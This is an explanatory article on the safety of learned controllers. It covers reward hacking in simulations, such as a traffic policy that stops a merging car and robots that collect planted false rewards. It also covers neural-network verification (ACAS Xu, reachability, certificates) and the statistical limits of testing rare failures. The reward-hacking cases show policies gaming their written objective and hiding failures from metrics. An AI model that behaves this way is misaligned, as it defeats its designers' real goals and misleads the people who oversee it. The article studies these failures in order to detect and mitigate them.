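One of the sudden drops involved cars joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average journey, and the substitute was a high average speed. Policies with small networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped the merging car on the slip road, which raised the average speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all ten travel at 20 metres per second. If it stays on the slip road, nine travel at 25 and one at 0, so the average is 22.5. But the average journey gets much longer, because the stopped car never arrives.

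Other changes that gave a policy more control over its actions had similar effects. Finer control of acceleration in the traffic task lowered the true score and left the substitute score about the same. In the video game, longer training improved both scores at first and then lowered the true one.

Some of the five cases are less convincing as exploits than others. In the insulin task, the substitute reward was based on the patient's medical risk and the true reward on the cost of treatment. The larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. The extra insulin, at about $0.32 a unit, cost more than was saved on emergency visits, at about $1,350 each. Many patients would prefer that policy. The result shows a gap between two goals, and Pan and colleagues chose which one to treat as the true reward.

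They also tested whether exploits arise only when the substitute is a poor match for the real goal. Policies exploited the substitute even though the two scores had a strong positive correlation in most cases. A designer who compared the scores on ordinary behaviour would have seen no sign of a problem. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a training method that takes this into account. Someone first chooses a level of correlation. The method then considers every true reward that would have that correlation with the written one, and trains the policy to do well on whichever of them it scores worst on.

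The most direct recent evidence on physical control comes from Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. They hid a false source of reward in each of three standard simulated robots:

| Robot | What triggers the false reward | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Two-jointed arm that reaches for a target | Staying in one small region for 15 frames in a row, which pays 50 points once | A hidden button |
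| Four-legged walker | Hitting the ground hard while moving forward | A motion sensor that saturates |
| Two-legged runner | Keeping its front end low at high speed | A failing optical speed sensor |

Random movements were unlikely to trigger any of these false rewards. Even so, over ten training runs per task, an ordinary learning algorithm learned to collect them at the expense of the real task. The same algorithm did well when trained on the true reward. Stopping training before the policy found the exploit avoided the problem, but that policy did much worse than one trained on the true reward.

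Opryshko and colleagues propose filtering the experience a policy learns from. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the software trains two copies of the policy, one with that experience and one without. It scores both using estimates it began building from exploit-free data, and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores lower. Policies trained this way performed about as well as those trained on the true reward, though training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. The filter cannot catch a flaw already present in the early data. It would probably let through the reward for riding towards the goal, since a policy collects that reward even early in training.

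All of these experiments, including those with the bicycle and the hotel-room valve, used simulations. They are strong evidence that learners find flaws in a reward when the flaws exist, but much weaker evidence about how often engineers leave such flaws in the rewards for real plants, or how often controllers in those plants exploit them.

### What a reader of the reward could have found

An inspector can find some of these exploits on paper with a few routine checks. Adding up the reward around a closed loop would have shown that the bicycle could earn reward by riding in circles. An inspector can also, as Ali and colleagues in effect did, calculate the reward for extreme actions, such as keeping a valve fully shut for a whole day.

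In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) removed the penalty for twisting the waist from a simulated humanoid robot's reward, because it came from the settings for a robot that turns in a different way. The waist then sat at its 45° limit on every step. Listing everything the policy controls and checking for anything the reward leaves out would have caught this fault, whereas the training statistics made the faulty policy look better than the corrected one. It scored 27.4 against 25.7, and fell in 2.8% of cases against 5.3%.

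Other exploits depend on the machine being controlled as well as the reward formula. Bora also found that the robot crept forward whenever the command was to stand still. For that command the reward was exp(−v²/0.25), where *v* is the speed in metres per second. This reward is highest at zero speed but nearly flat around it, so a robot drifting at 0.05 metres per second still gets 99% of the reward, and at 0.2 it gets 85%. If moving forward makes balancing even slightly easier, the robot can earn more total reward by drifting. A careful reader could notice that the formula is flat near zero, but would need to know how the robot balances to predict that it would drift, and in which direction. Adding a penalty proportional to speed, which is not flat near zero, cut the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

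The motorway case is harder still. A reader who thought of parking the merging car could have worked out from the reward formula that it would score well, but not whether a given policy had learned to do it, because the formula was the same for the small networks that merged and the large ones that didn't. The theory has a similar limit. Skalse and colleagues call a written reward hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that showing such a pair exists doesn't reveal whether the trained policy will be harmful, or how harmful.

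The reward formula may not reveal a faulty sensor. A reward for forward speed is sensible for a running robot, and it goes wrong only when the speed reading is wrong. To detect that error, someone has to check the reading against an independent measurement of the robot's movement.

Watching for bad behaviour is also difficult. Pan and colleagues tried to automate it with detectors that compared a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy that people had checked. They measured how often each detector would rate a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, where guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 45% to 89% depending on the task, and every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

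A badly chosen measurement can also hide a plainly visible failure. Bora trained the humanoid to lift one leg, and the software made the exercise harder whenever the error, averaged across the joints and the whole motion, was below 0.25 radians. The policy kept both feet on the ground. The robot's hip missed the target by 59°, or about 1 radian, but the other joints had little to do and the miss lasted for only part of the motion. The average error was therefore no higher than 0.07 radians, and the software raised the difficulty at every check. Counting falls would not have revealed the problem, because a robot with both feet down never falls. Bora's replacement test uses the largest error of any joint that is supposed to move, and requires the lifted foot to carry less than 1 newton.

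## Can a trained policy be proved safe before it is switched on?

A mathematical proof can show how a trained policy behaves in every case within a stated range, which reading its reward formula cannot do. Researchers attempt two kinds of proof. The first covers the network alone and bounds its outputs over a region of inputs. The second covers the closed loop and shows that every path the network and plant can take together stays safe. Operators need the second kind, which builds on the methods used for the first.

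### Bounding a network's output

Many of the networks that researchers try to verify are built from ReLUs (rectified linear units), neurons that add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the network is linear, and the shortcut used for a bracket still works. But 300 ReLUs have up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

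Verifiers avoid listing the patterns by computing bounds. Suppose a network controls a reversible heat pump. Its input *x* is the temperature error in degrees, and its output *y* is how hard the pump works, whether heating or cooling. It has two hidden neurons, as in a small example that Katz and colleagues use:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

An inspector wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.2 while the error is between −1 and 1. The crudest method passes intervals through the network. Each hidden neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2, which doesn't prove the property. The bound is loose because it allows both neurons to output 1 at once, which no single error could cause.

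Linear bound propagation keeps *x* in the calculation. For any *z* between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Therefore

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The *x* terms cancel, and the property holds for all the infinitely many inputs in the range.

In larger networks, linear bounds are often too loose as well, so the verifier splits the problem into parts, a procedure called branch-and-bound. In the example, h₁ is 0 when *x* is negative, and even the interval method then gives *y* ≤ 1. It gives the same bound when *x* is positive. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved the property on every part or found an input that violates it. The best tools in 2026 combine branch-and-bound with linear bounds and run on graphics processors, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues,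 2026).

### Ten properties of a collision-avoidance system

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a system under development that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its inputs are the distance and angle to an intruder, the intruder's heading, both speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advice. It outputs one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

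Engineers first computed the advice offline from a probabilistic model of encounters and stored it in a table. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 networks to reproduce it in under 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and covers one combination of previous advice and time to loss of vertical separation. The networks did not learn by trial and error, but the proof methods don't depend on where the weights came from, so they also apply to policies trained with reinforcement learning. However, an inspector can compare these networks with the original table, which isn't possible for a policy learned from scratch.

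Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of a controller that scores each possible piece of advice and gives the one with the lowest score. For each property, their tool searched for an input that would make the controller violate it. If the search ruled out every possible input, the property was proved.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 |
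| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| The advice is consistent in a given region, such as "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left (four properties) | 1 each | Proved |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
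| With a large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

The totals are 130 proofs, 36 violations and 5 timeouts. Verification was slow at the time, and the 41 proofs in the top row took almost 110 hours altogether.

The 35 violations in the second row came from a problem with the property. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may not output "clear of conflict" even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers judged this acceptable. The violation in the last row was a real error, an input for which the network's output differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

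### From one decision to a whole flight

Each of the ten properties concerns a single decision, so a network that satisfies them may still advise a turn too late or reverse it a few seconds later. To rule this out, a verifier must also track the aircraft's motion over time.

The usual method, forward reachability, computes a set for each time step that contains every state the plant could be in. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that many steps. But the computed sets can grow much larger than the sets of states the plant can actually reach. One example is the rule that pushes back with 0.8 times the error, on the plant where one unit of push moves the system by one unit. If the error starts between 0 and 1, it is between 0 and 0.2 after one step. A verifier that bounds the push separately adds a push between −0.8 and 0 to an error between 0 and 1, and gets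 a range from −0.8 to 1. This range is too wide because the calculation ignores the fact that a larger error produces a larger push. The computed range gets 1.8 times wider with each step, while the true range shrinks to a fifth of its width. After ten steps, the computed range is 357 wide and the true one is about a ten-millionth wide.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from every near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft had no vertical separation and were less than 500 feet apart horizontally. They computed which states could have led there one second earlier, then one second before that, and so on. If the chain reached a state in which the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, they had found a complete path from a valid start to a near collision.

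To make the search finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. Each network could then receive only a limited number of inputs, and the software ran it on the relevant ones. They also assumed, generously, that the sensors were perfect, that the aircraft followed all advice exactly and immediately, and that the intruder flew straight at a constant speed.

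The attempt to prove safety over the full range of speeds failed, usually within a minute. The near collisions also happened when Bak and Tran replayed the same starting states with the original networks, so rounding did not cause them. In one case, an aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster one behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the near collision, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180° to 180°. These angles are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input scale, and Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause.

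Bak and Tran did prove, more narrowly, that the rounded system is safe when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder flies at any speed in the design range. The proof took about 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It does not apply to the original networks, which have no rounding step, and they found a near collision with those networks when the system's own aircraft flew at 964.1 feet per second, just below the proven range. The proof also checks separation only once a second. Two aircraft closing head-on at full speed cover 2,400 feet in that time, so a path could in principle cross the danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran say the analysis could be extended to continuous time.

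Random simulation would probably have missed that case. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters and found an average of 17 near collisions per batch when the aircraft stayed at the same height, and 0.07 when their vertical separation was shrinking, as it was in the case at 964.1 feet per second. In 150 million simulations with shrinking separation, no near collision involved an own-aircraft speed above 343 feet per second.

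The two studies are consistent. Katz and colleagues proved that the networks give sensible advice in certain situations, and Bak and Tran showed that a series of such decisions can still end badly. Since Bak and Tran analysed the networks but not the original table, their result doesn't show whether compressing the table caused the failures.

### Certificates that cover unlimited time

Reachability covers a fixed number of steps. A certificate can cover all future time, by means of a function of the state that changes in only one direction. Write x′ for the state one step after *x*, with the policy choosing the action. A Lyapunov function *V* shows that the system returns to a target state x*. Within a given region, it has to satisfy

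- V(x*) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other state
- V(x′) < V(x) for every state except x*

*V* is like height in a bowl with the target at the bottom. If every step leads downhill, the system ends up at the target. The system must also be unable to leave the region, so designers usually define the region as all states below some height *c*.

For the rule that pushes against the error by 0.8 times its size, the squared error can serve as *V*. If the plant moves *g* units for each unit of push, the next error is (1 − 0.8*g*) times the current one, so each step multiplies *V* by (1 − 0.8*g*)². The certificate holds when this factor is below 1, which is true for any *g* between 0 and 2.5. For example, the factor is 0.04 at *g* = 1, but it rises to 1.96 at *g* = 3, where the certificate fails.

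A barrier certificate shows only that the system never enters an unsafe state. It is a function *B* with

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
- B(x′) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0

The system thus starts on the safe side of the line where *B* is zero, and no step takes it across. Suppose the error starts within 1 of the setpoint, anything beyond 1.5 is unsafe, and a disturbance shifts the error by up to 0.5 at each step. With *g* = 1, an error of at most 1 becomes at most 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, so B(x) = |x| − 1 is a valid barrier. The disturbance may keep the error away from zero forever, but it can't make the system unsafe. (Engineers can also enforce a barrier condition while the system runs.)

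Both kinds of certificate reduce a question about all future time to one about a single step from each state in a region. Tools that bound a network's output can therefore check that step, if someone builds the plant equations into the network. People can rarely guess a suitable function for a neural policy, so researchers train another network to serve as one and then try to verify it. If they fail, the policy may still be safe, because a different function might have worked.

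Ladner and colleagues describe two sets of test problems of this kind. In the first, which has nine control tasks with two to six state dimensions, tools must check whether a learned safety certificate holds everywhere in a bounded region. The second concerns the stability of a simplified drone moving in two dimensions. Its designers replaced the drone's equations with a small network trained to imitate them, so that the tools would not have to handle trigonometry. Any proof therefore applies to this approximation, and someone would have to bound its error before applying the result to the original equations, let alone to a real drone.

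### How large a system the tools can handle

Tools for verifying networks on their own have improved a great deal. Some of the original checks of ACAS Xu properties took days, while the 2026 competition included 186 checks of such properties with a limit of 116 seconds each. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, but the properties checked for it concern small changes to particular pictures.

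Closed-loop proofs cover much smaller systems. Akinwande and colleagues compared their own tool, CLIPPER, with five others on 12 problems, running each plant in discrete time steps. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, was the strongest of the others. These are six of the problems, all with requirements that sampling had not shown to be false:

| System | State dimensions | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
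|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | No proof |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Navigation task | 4 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No proof | No proof |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 50 | No proof | No proof |

No tool in the comparison solved either of the last two. The docking problem has only four dimensions, so size alone doesn't determine what is feasible.

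The claims behind these run times are also modest. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems in an annual closed-loop competition, which four tools entered in 2026. The cruise controller has five layers of 20 neurons. It must keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front brakes, given starting speeds known to within 0.2 units. The unicycle's controller has 500 neurons, and the unicycle's starting position may vary by only 0.05 in each direction. The proof for the unicycle therefore covers a tiny set of starting positions, and covering a whole car park would take a great many such proofs or much looser bounds.

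These results also depend on how each tool represents the loop. The competition's plants follow continuous equations, but its discrete versions assume that the rate of change stays constant during each step. The tool immrax lets the network respond continuously instead of at fixed intervals. In the 2025 round, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues found that immrax's version of the problem differed from the one the other tools used, which led to conflicting results on two of the systems.

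Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, are more optimistic about networks of the size found in control tasks. They cite a closed-loop proof for an emergency braking controller trained by reinforcement learning, so such proofs are not limited to networks that imitate a table. But their optimism about size is mostly about verifying networks as components, which is easier than verifying the closed loop. The chiller controller of Luo and colleagues, which has 50 readings and ten networks, is much larger than any system in the table above.

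Verifiers can have bugs too. The competition for tools that verify networks on their own grew from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to eleven teams with 13 tools in 2026. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked the required counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but the installed network rounds its numbers, so a property that holds by a very small margin on paper can fail in the running program. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require tools to produce a proof for every property they claim to have verified, so that other software could check the claim.

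### Replacing the network with something readable

Engineers can try to replace a large network with a rule that people can read, instead of proving things about the network itself. In distillation, software records the actions the network takes in many states and fits a decision tree or a short program to them. A tree is a series of tests, such as whether the error is above 0.5, and each sequence of results leads to an action. An inspector can read a small tree, and a verifier can check it branch by branch.

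The tree only approximates the network, and in a closed loop the difference can change how the system behaves. Suppose a tree with four outcomes replaces the 0.8 rule for errors between −1 and 1. It pushes back with 0.6 if the error is 0.5 or more in either direction, and with 0.2 otherwise. It treats an error of zero as positive. Starting from 1, the error falls to 0.4, 0.2 and 0, then swings between −0.2 and 0 forever. Under the original rule, it would keep getting closer to zero. A tree with eight outcomes would halve the swing but take twice as long to read.

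The loss of performance in published experiments ranges from none to noticeable. In the 2018 paper *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama extracted decision trees that performed as well as the original networks at balancing a pole on a cart and playing versions of the video game Pong. They also proved that the pole-balancing tree was stable. Also in 2018, Verma and colleagues searched for short programs to drive a simulated racing car. The programs steered more smoothly than a neural policy but took longer to complete a lap. These results are encouraging for simple tasks but are weak evidence about a plant with 50 sensors, for which a faithful tree might be too long for anyone to read.

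ACAS Xu began as a table and was later converted to neural networks. Bak and Tran partly reverse that change by rounding the networks' inputs. A network that receives only rounded inputs behaves like a large table, whatever its internal structure, which makes it easier to verify but no easier to understand. They expect the rounding to reduce performance only slightly.

Researchers can also use a simple rule for the proof and leave the network in control. In one problem that Ladner and colleagues describe, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Researchers approximated the network with a set of linear rules, each valid in one region, and gave each rule a margin of error. If a verifier proves that the network always stays within these margins, a safety proof that allows for any action within them also covers the network. This method does not reduce the network's performance, but wide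 margins may make the safety proof impossible.

### What a proof leaves open

Every closed-loop proof depends on the plant model. The certificate for the 0.8 rule is valid up to *g* = 2.5, so it tolerates a fair amount of model error, but it guarantees nothing for a plant where *g* is 3. The proof cannot establish which plant is in the building. An inspector can ask for a proof that covers a range of plants, which is harder to produce, but must still justify the range by measurement.

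The specification can also be wrong. When Katz and colleagues' tool reported 35 violations of a badly chosen property, people investigated them and found the mistake. A missing property produces no violations to investigate. Bak and Tran's narrower proof assumes that the intruder flies straight, so it does not cover an intruder that turns. Some requirements are hard to write down. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists the limited range of properties that people can express for neural networks as a current challenge, along with scale and the difficulty of correctly modeling the environment in which a policy learns.

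The model used in a proof usually leaves out the sensors. A proof that treated the two mismatched thermometers on Luo and colleagues' chiller as equal would not have applied to the real plant. Cameras are harder to model, because nobody has an equation for every picture a camera might take. For the taxiing aircraft, researchers put a second network in front of the controller. This network generates the runway image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A proof about the combined network covers only the images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

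Zheng and colleagues argue that a verified property offers practical assurance only when it is linked to the requirements of the whole system and to assumptions about its surroundings. They propose a contract for each component that states those assumptions, including sensor quality, delays and operating conditions. They would also focus proofs on the parts of a system whose correctness can be specified precisely, and use tests to look for cases where the physical system breaks the assumptions.

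## How much can testing show about rare states?

Engineers can test a controller by running it on the real plant and counting the failures. This needs no equations for the plant, so it avoids the main weakness of a closed-loop proof. But a controller can do well for months and then fail when the plant enters a rare state, one that seldom or never occurred in training and testing. A test record with no failures can therefore rule out very little, as a short calculation shows.

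### What a trial without failures rules out

Suppose a controller has the same probability *p* of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. It gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value left satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

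p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, for example, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1%.

A learned chiller controller that runs on alternate days for three months, the schedule Luo and colleagues used, runs for 45 days. If it has no serious failures in that time, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/45, or 6.7% of days, which still allows about 24 failures a year. Lowering the bound to one failure a year would take 1,095 days without a serious failure, or six years of alternate days.

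Counting decisions instead of days doesn't change the bound on yearly failures, because it multiplies both the number of clean trials and the yearly opportunities to fail by 288. At one decision every five minutes, the controller made 12,960 decisions, so the bound per decision is only 0.023%. But it would make 105,120 decisions in a full year, so the yearly bound is again about 24 failures.

Even 24 is optimistic, because the trials are not independent. The weather, the load and the machines are almost the same at 2:05 pm as at 2 pm, so a controller that handles one will probably handle the other. Consecutive days are also similar. Suppose the weather comes in five-day spells, and a controller that fails on one day of a spell fails on all five. The three months then contain only 18 independent trials, and the exact formula gives a bound of 15%, or 56 bad days a year.

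Changing seasons are a bigger problem, since the bound applies only to days like those in the trial. If the trial ran in spring and included three very hot days without a failure, the controller could still fail on up to 63% of very hot days. If it included no very hot days, the trial puts no bound on the failure rate in such weather.

### Failure rates too low to measure

A building owner might tolerate a few warm afternoons a year. Designers of flight controls can't tolerate failures that often, and have traditionally aimed for a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ over a mission of one to ten hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing such targets would require.

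A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours means an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. A single copy of the system would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running side by side would run for about 114 years before the first one failed. Demonstrating the target with the rule of three would take three times as long, with no failures in that time.

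On their scale, more than one failure per 1,000 hours counts as low reliability, the lowest class. The chiller trial's 45 days without a failure amount to 1,080 hours, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at one every 360 hours. Finishing that trial without a failure would therefore not show that the controller was better than the lowest class.

Butler and Finelli also assumed a constant failure rate. If the rate changes over time, as it would with the seasons, testers have to estimate it separately for each period, which takes even longer.

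Even if a program improves with each repair, testing can take too long to find all the faults that must be fixed to meet the 10⁻⁹ target. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to under 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but at ten inputs a second it would take about 340,000 years just to find the 23rd fault.

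If we knew that several versions of a program failed independently, voting among them would make it easier to show that failures are rare, but independence is itself very hard to establish. If three versions each failed independently once in a million runs, two of them would fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that people can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability.

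Testing can show more when the plant is slow and the target is modest. Butler and Finelli point out that testers can cover a lot of operating time if the system makes few decisions and each one runs quickly. At the speed they assume, a tenth of a second per decision, a chiller controller would run through 30 simulated years in under four days. If it had no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate would be one in ten years. But the result would apply only to the simulated plant and weather, and simulators have errors.

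### Searching for failures directly

Random testing mostly covers situations that the controller handles easily. An adversarial search looks for situations where the controller fails. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) compared the two approaches on controllers for a simulated car and a simulated humanoid robot, both trained with reinforcement learning at DeepMind.

Examples of failure can guide a search for more failures, but a well-trained policy produces very few. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from earlier in training, when the policy failed more often. They trained a second network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions. The search drew a batch of ordinary starting conditions, ran the finished policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the policy failed.

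| | Humanoid | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Starting condition | Standing posture | Shape of the track |
| Failure | Head drops below a set height | Any collision with a wall |
| Runs to find one failure, random testing | 110,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs to find one failure, search | 33 | 5 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 510,000 | 11,000 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, guided sampling | 15,000 | 750 |

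The figures for finding a failure are medians over five policies. The figures for estimating the rate are the number of runs needed for the estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time.

Random testing could easily have made the humanoid look safe. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 330,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 110,000. The policy had trained on fewer than 300,000 runs, and people usually test for much less time than they train. The search cut the expected time to find a failure from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

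The method works only if the weaker policies fail in ways related to how the finished one fails. A similar assumption failed in one case for a simpler search that replayed starting conditions from past failures. The search was often much faster than random testing, but one humanoid policy had learned to handle the particular cases it had practised, so none of the old starts made it fall, although it still fell from others.

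Uesato and colleagues searched only over how each run began. Adaptive stress testing also searches over what happens during the run, as *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning picks a disturbance at each step, and the simulator reports whether the controller has failed. The adversary looks for the most probable failure, since almost any controller will fail in a sufficiently violent storm. If one huge gust has a probability of one in a million and three moderate gusts have a probability of 1/20 each, the moderate sequence is 125 times as likely (assuming independence), so a search that found both would rank it higher.

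Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system to find the most likely flight paths that ended in a mid-air collision. The method doesn't require access to the controller's internals, so testers can use it on networks too large for a verifier. Unlike a completed proof, however, a search that finds no failures doesn't rule them out, because it may have missed the states where they occur.

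If testers don't know where the failures are, they can spread their tests more widely. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends spacing tests evenly as a fallback when the most difficult tasks don't reveal a failure. Some of the methods it discusses assume that failures cluster, in which case a test right next to a success is less informative than one farther away.

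### From failures to a failure rate

Finding a failure in 33 runs doesn't mean that the policy fails once in 33 runs, because the search picked difficult starts on purpose. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each run a weight:

weight = probability under ordinary conditions / probability under the test's conditions

Suppose one start in 1,000 is awkward, and the controller fails on 10% of awkward starts and never on the others, so its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If a tester makes half of 1,000 runs awkward, about 50 will fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, which is again 1 in 10,000. Random testing would need about 500,000 runs to produce 50 failures.

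Uesato and colleagues also used the method to compare 50 versions of the humanoid policy saved during training. Under random testing, 36 of them never failed, so the tester could not rank those 36. The version selected by importance sampling was more than three times as reliable as the one selected by random testing.

The estimate can still be badly wrong if the tester misjudges which situations are dangerous. Suppose the controller in the example also fails on one ordinary start in 10,000, which doubles its failure rate. The 500 ordinary runs will probably contain no such failure, and the estimate will stay at about half the true value. If they do contain one, its weight is about 2, and the estimate jumps to about 21 in 10,000. The method is correct on average, but a small test can give an estimate that is far too low or far too high. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of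 Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that confidence in such estimates is hard to quantify when simulations are few, and proposes an estimator with guarantees for a limited number of samples.

Failures are also scarce in recent work on robots. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), the baseline failure rate for the four-legged Unitree Go2 is about 3.6 in 10,000 runs. Random testing would need, on average, about 2,800 runs to produce one failure and 280,000 to produce 100. If a real robot failed at the same rate, there would be a 98% chance of seeing no failures in 50 runs. The evaluation therefore uses importance sampling and gives every scenario some chance of being selected.

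When a test alters every step of a run, the run's weight is the product of the weights for each step. A hundred steps with a weight of 1.1 each give the run a weight of almost 14,000, so a single run can dominate the estimate. Long runs are therefore harder to reweight than unusual starting positions.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains on events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling in the settings that were easiest to verify. But these events came from randomness in the models' own outputs. In a chiller plant, many rare states come from weather, wear and faulty sensors, which a tester would have to model first. The result is encouraging about the statistics but isn't direct evidence about controllers.

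### The Unitree robots that thrashed

Two widely shared videos from 2025 show humanoid robots, apparently made by the Chinese company Unitree, flailing violently. One of the videos may show how a policy behaves in a state that its training didn't include, though the evidence for this is weak.

That video came from REK, a robot-combat company in San Francisco. In the clip, posted on 19 July, a robot hanging from a crane thrashes its arms and legs until the crane falls over. According to Futurism, Cix Liv, who runs REK, wrote that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". Ngo (2025) points out in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* that nobody had independently verified the clip, and some people suspected a publicity stunt. Ngo identifies the robot as Unitree's H1 model, whereas Futurism thought it was a G1.

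Liv's explanation is plausible. A standing robot balances by pushing against the floor, but a hanging robot's feet have nothing to push against. Similarly, if pushing had no effect on the plant, the simple rule that pushes back with 0.8 times the error would never stop pushing, because the error would never shrink. A PID loop would push harder and harder, because it also responds to accumulated error.

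A neural policy may respond less predictably. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes a related problem with falls. Training runs end when the robot can no longer recover, so the policy gets little training in those states and acts very erratically in them. Hanging isn't the same as falling, however, and Liv's short explanation doesn't establish whether REK's policy had ever trained without ground contact.

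The cause of the other incident is unknown. A clip that spread in early May shows what looks like an H1 flailing in a factory close to two workers. TechSpot reported that the cause was unclear and that Unitree had not commented. *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?* (Ngo, 2025) mentions preliminary reports of a coding error. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* raises the possibility, without confirmation from Unitree, that a tether on the robot's head upset its balance. Fox News presented the tether as the established cause, citing unnamed experts and investigators.

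Some coverage also mixes up the two incidents. Another Fox News article places Liv's robot in a factory in China, although it lists the May incident separately. The factory video is not usable evidence about learned policies, and the REK video is weak evidence because it relies on one person's explanation.

### Unsampled states and unimagined states

If Liv is right, the robot failed in a state that was common in its workplace. Futurism (2025) later described REK's four robots hanging from frames in the company's warehouse. Tests can still leave out such a state, because somebody has to define the test space by deciding what the tests will vary and over what range.

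An unsampled state is inside the test space, but no test has reached it. In Uesato and colleagues' humanoid experiment, 100,000 random runs might not include a standing posture that makes the robot fall. Search can help a great deal in finding such states, and in their experiment it took a median of 33 runs to find a failure.

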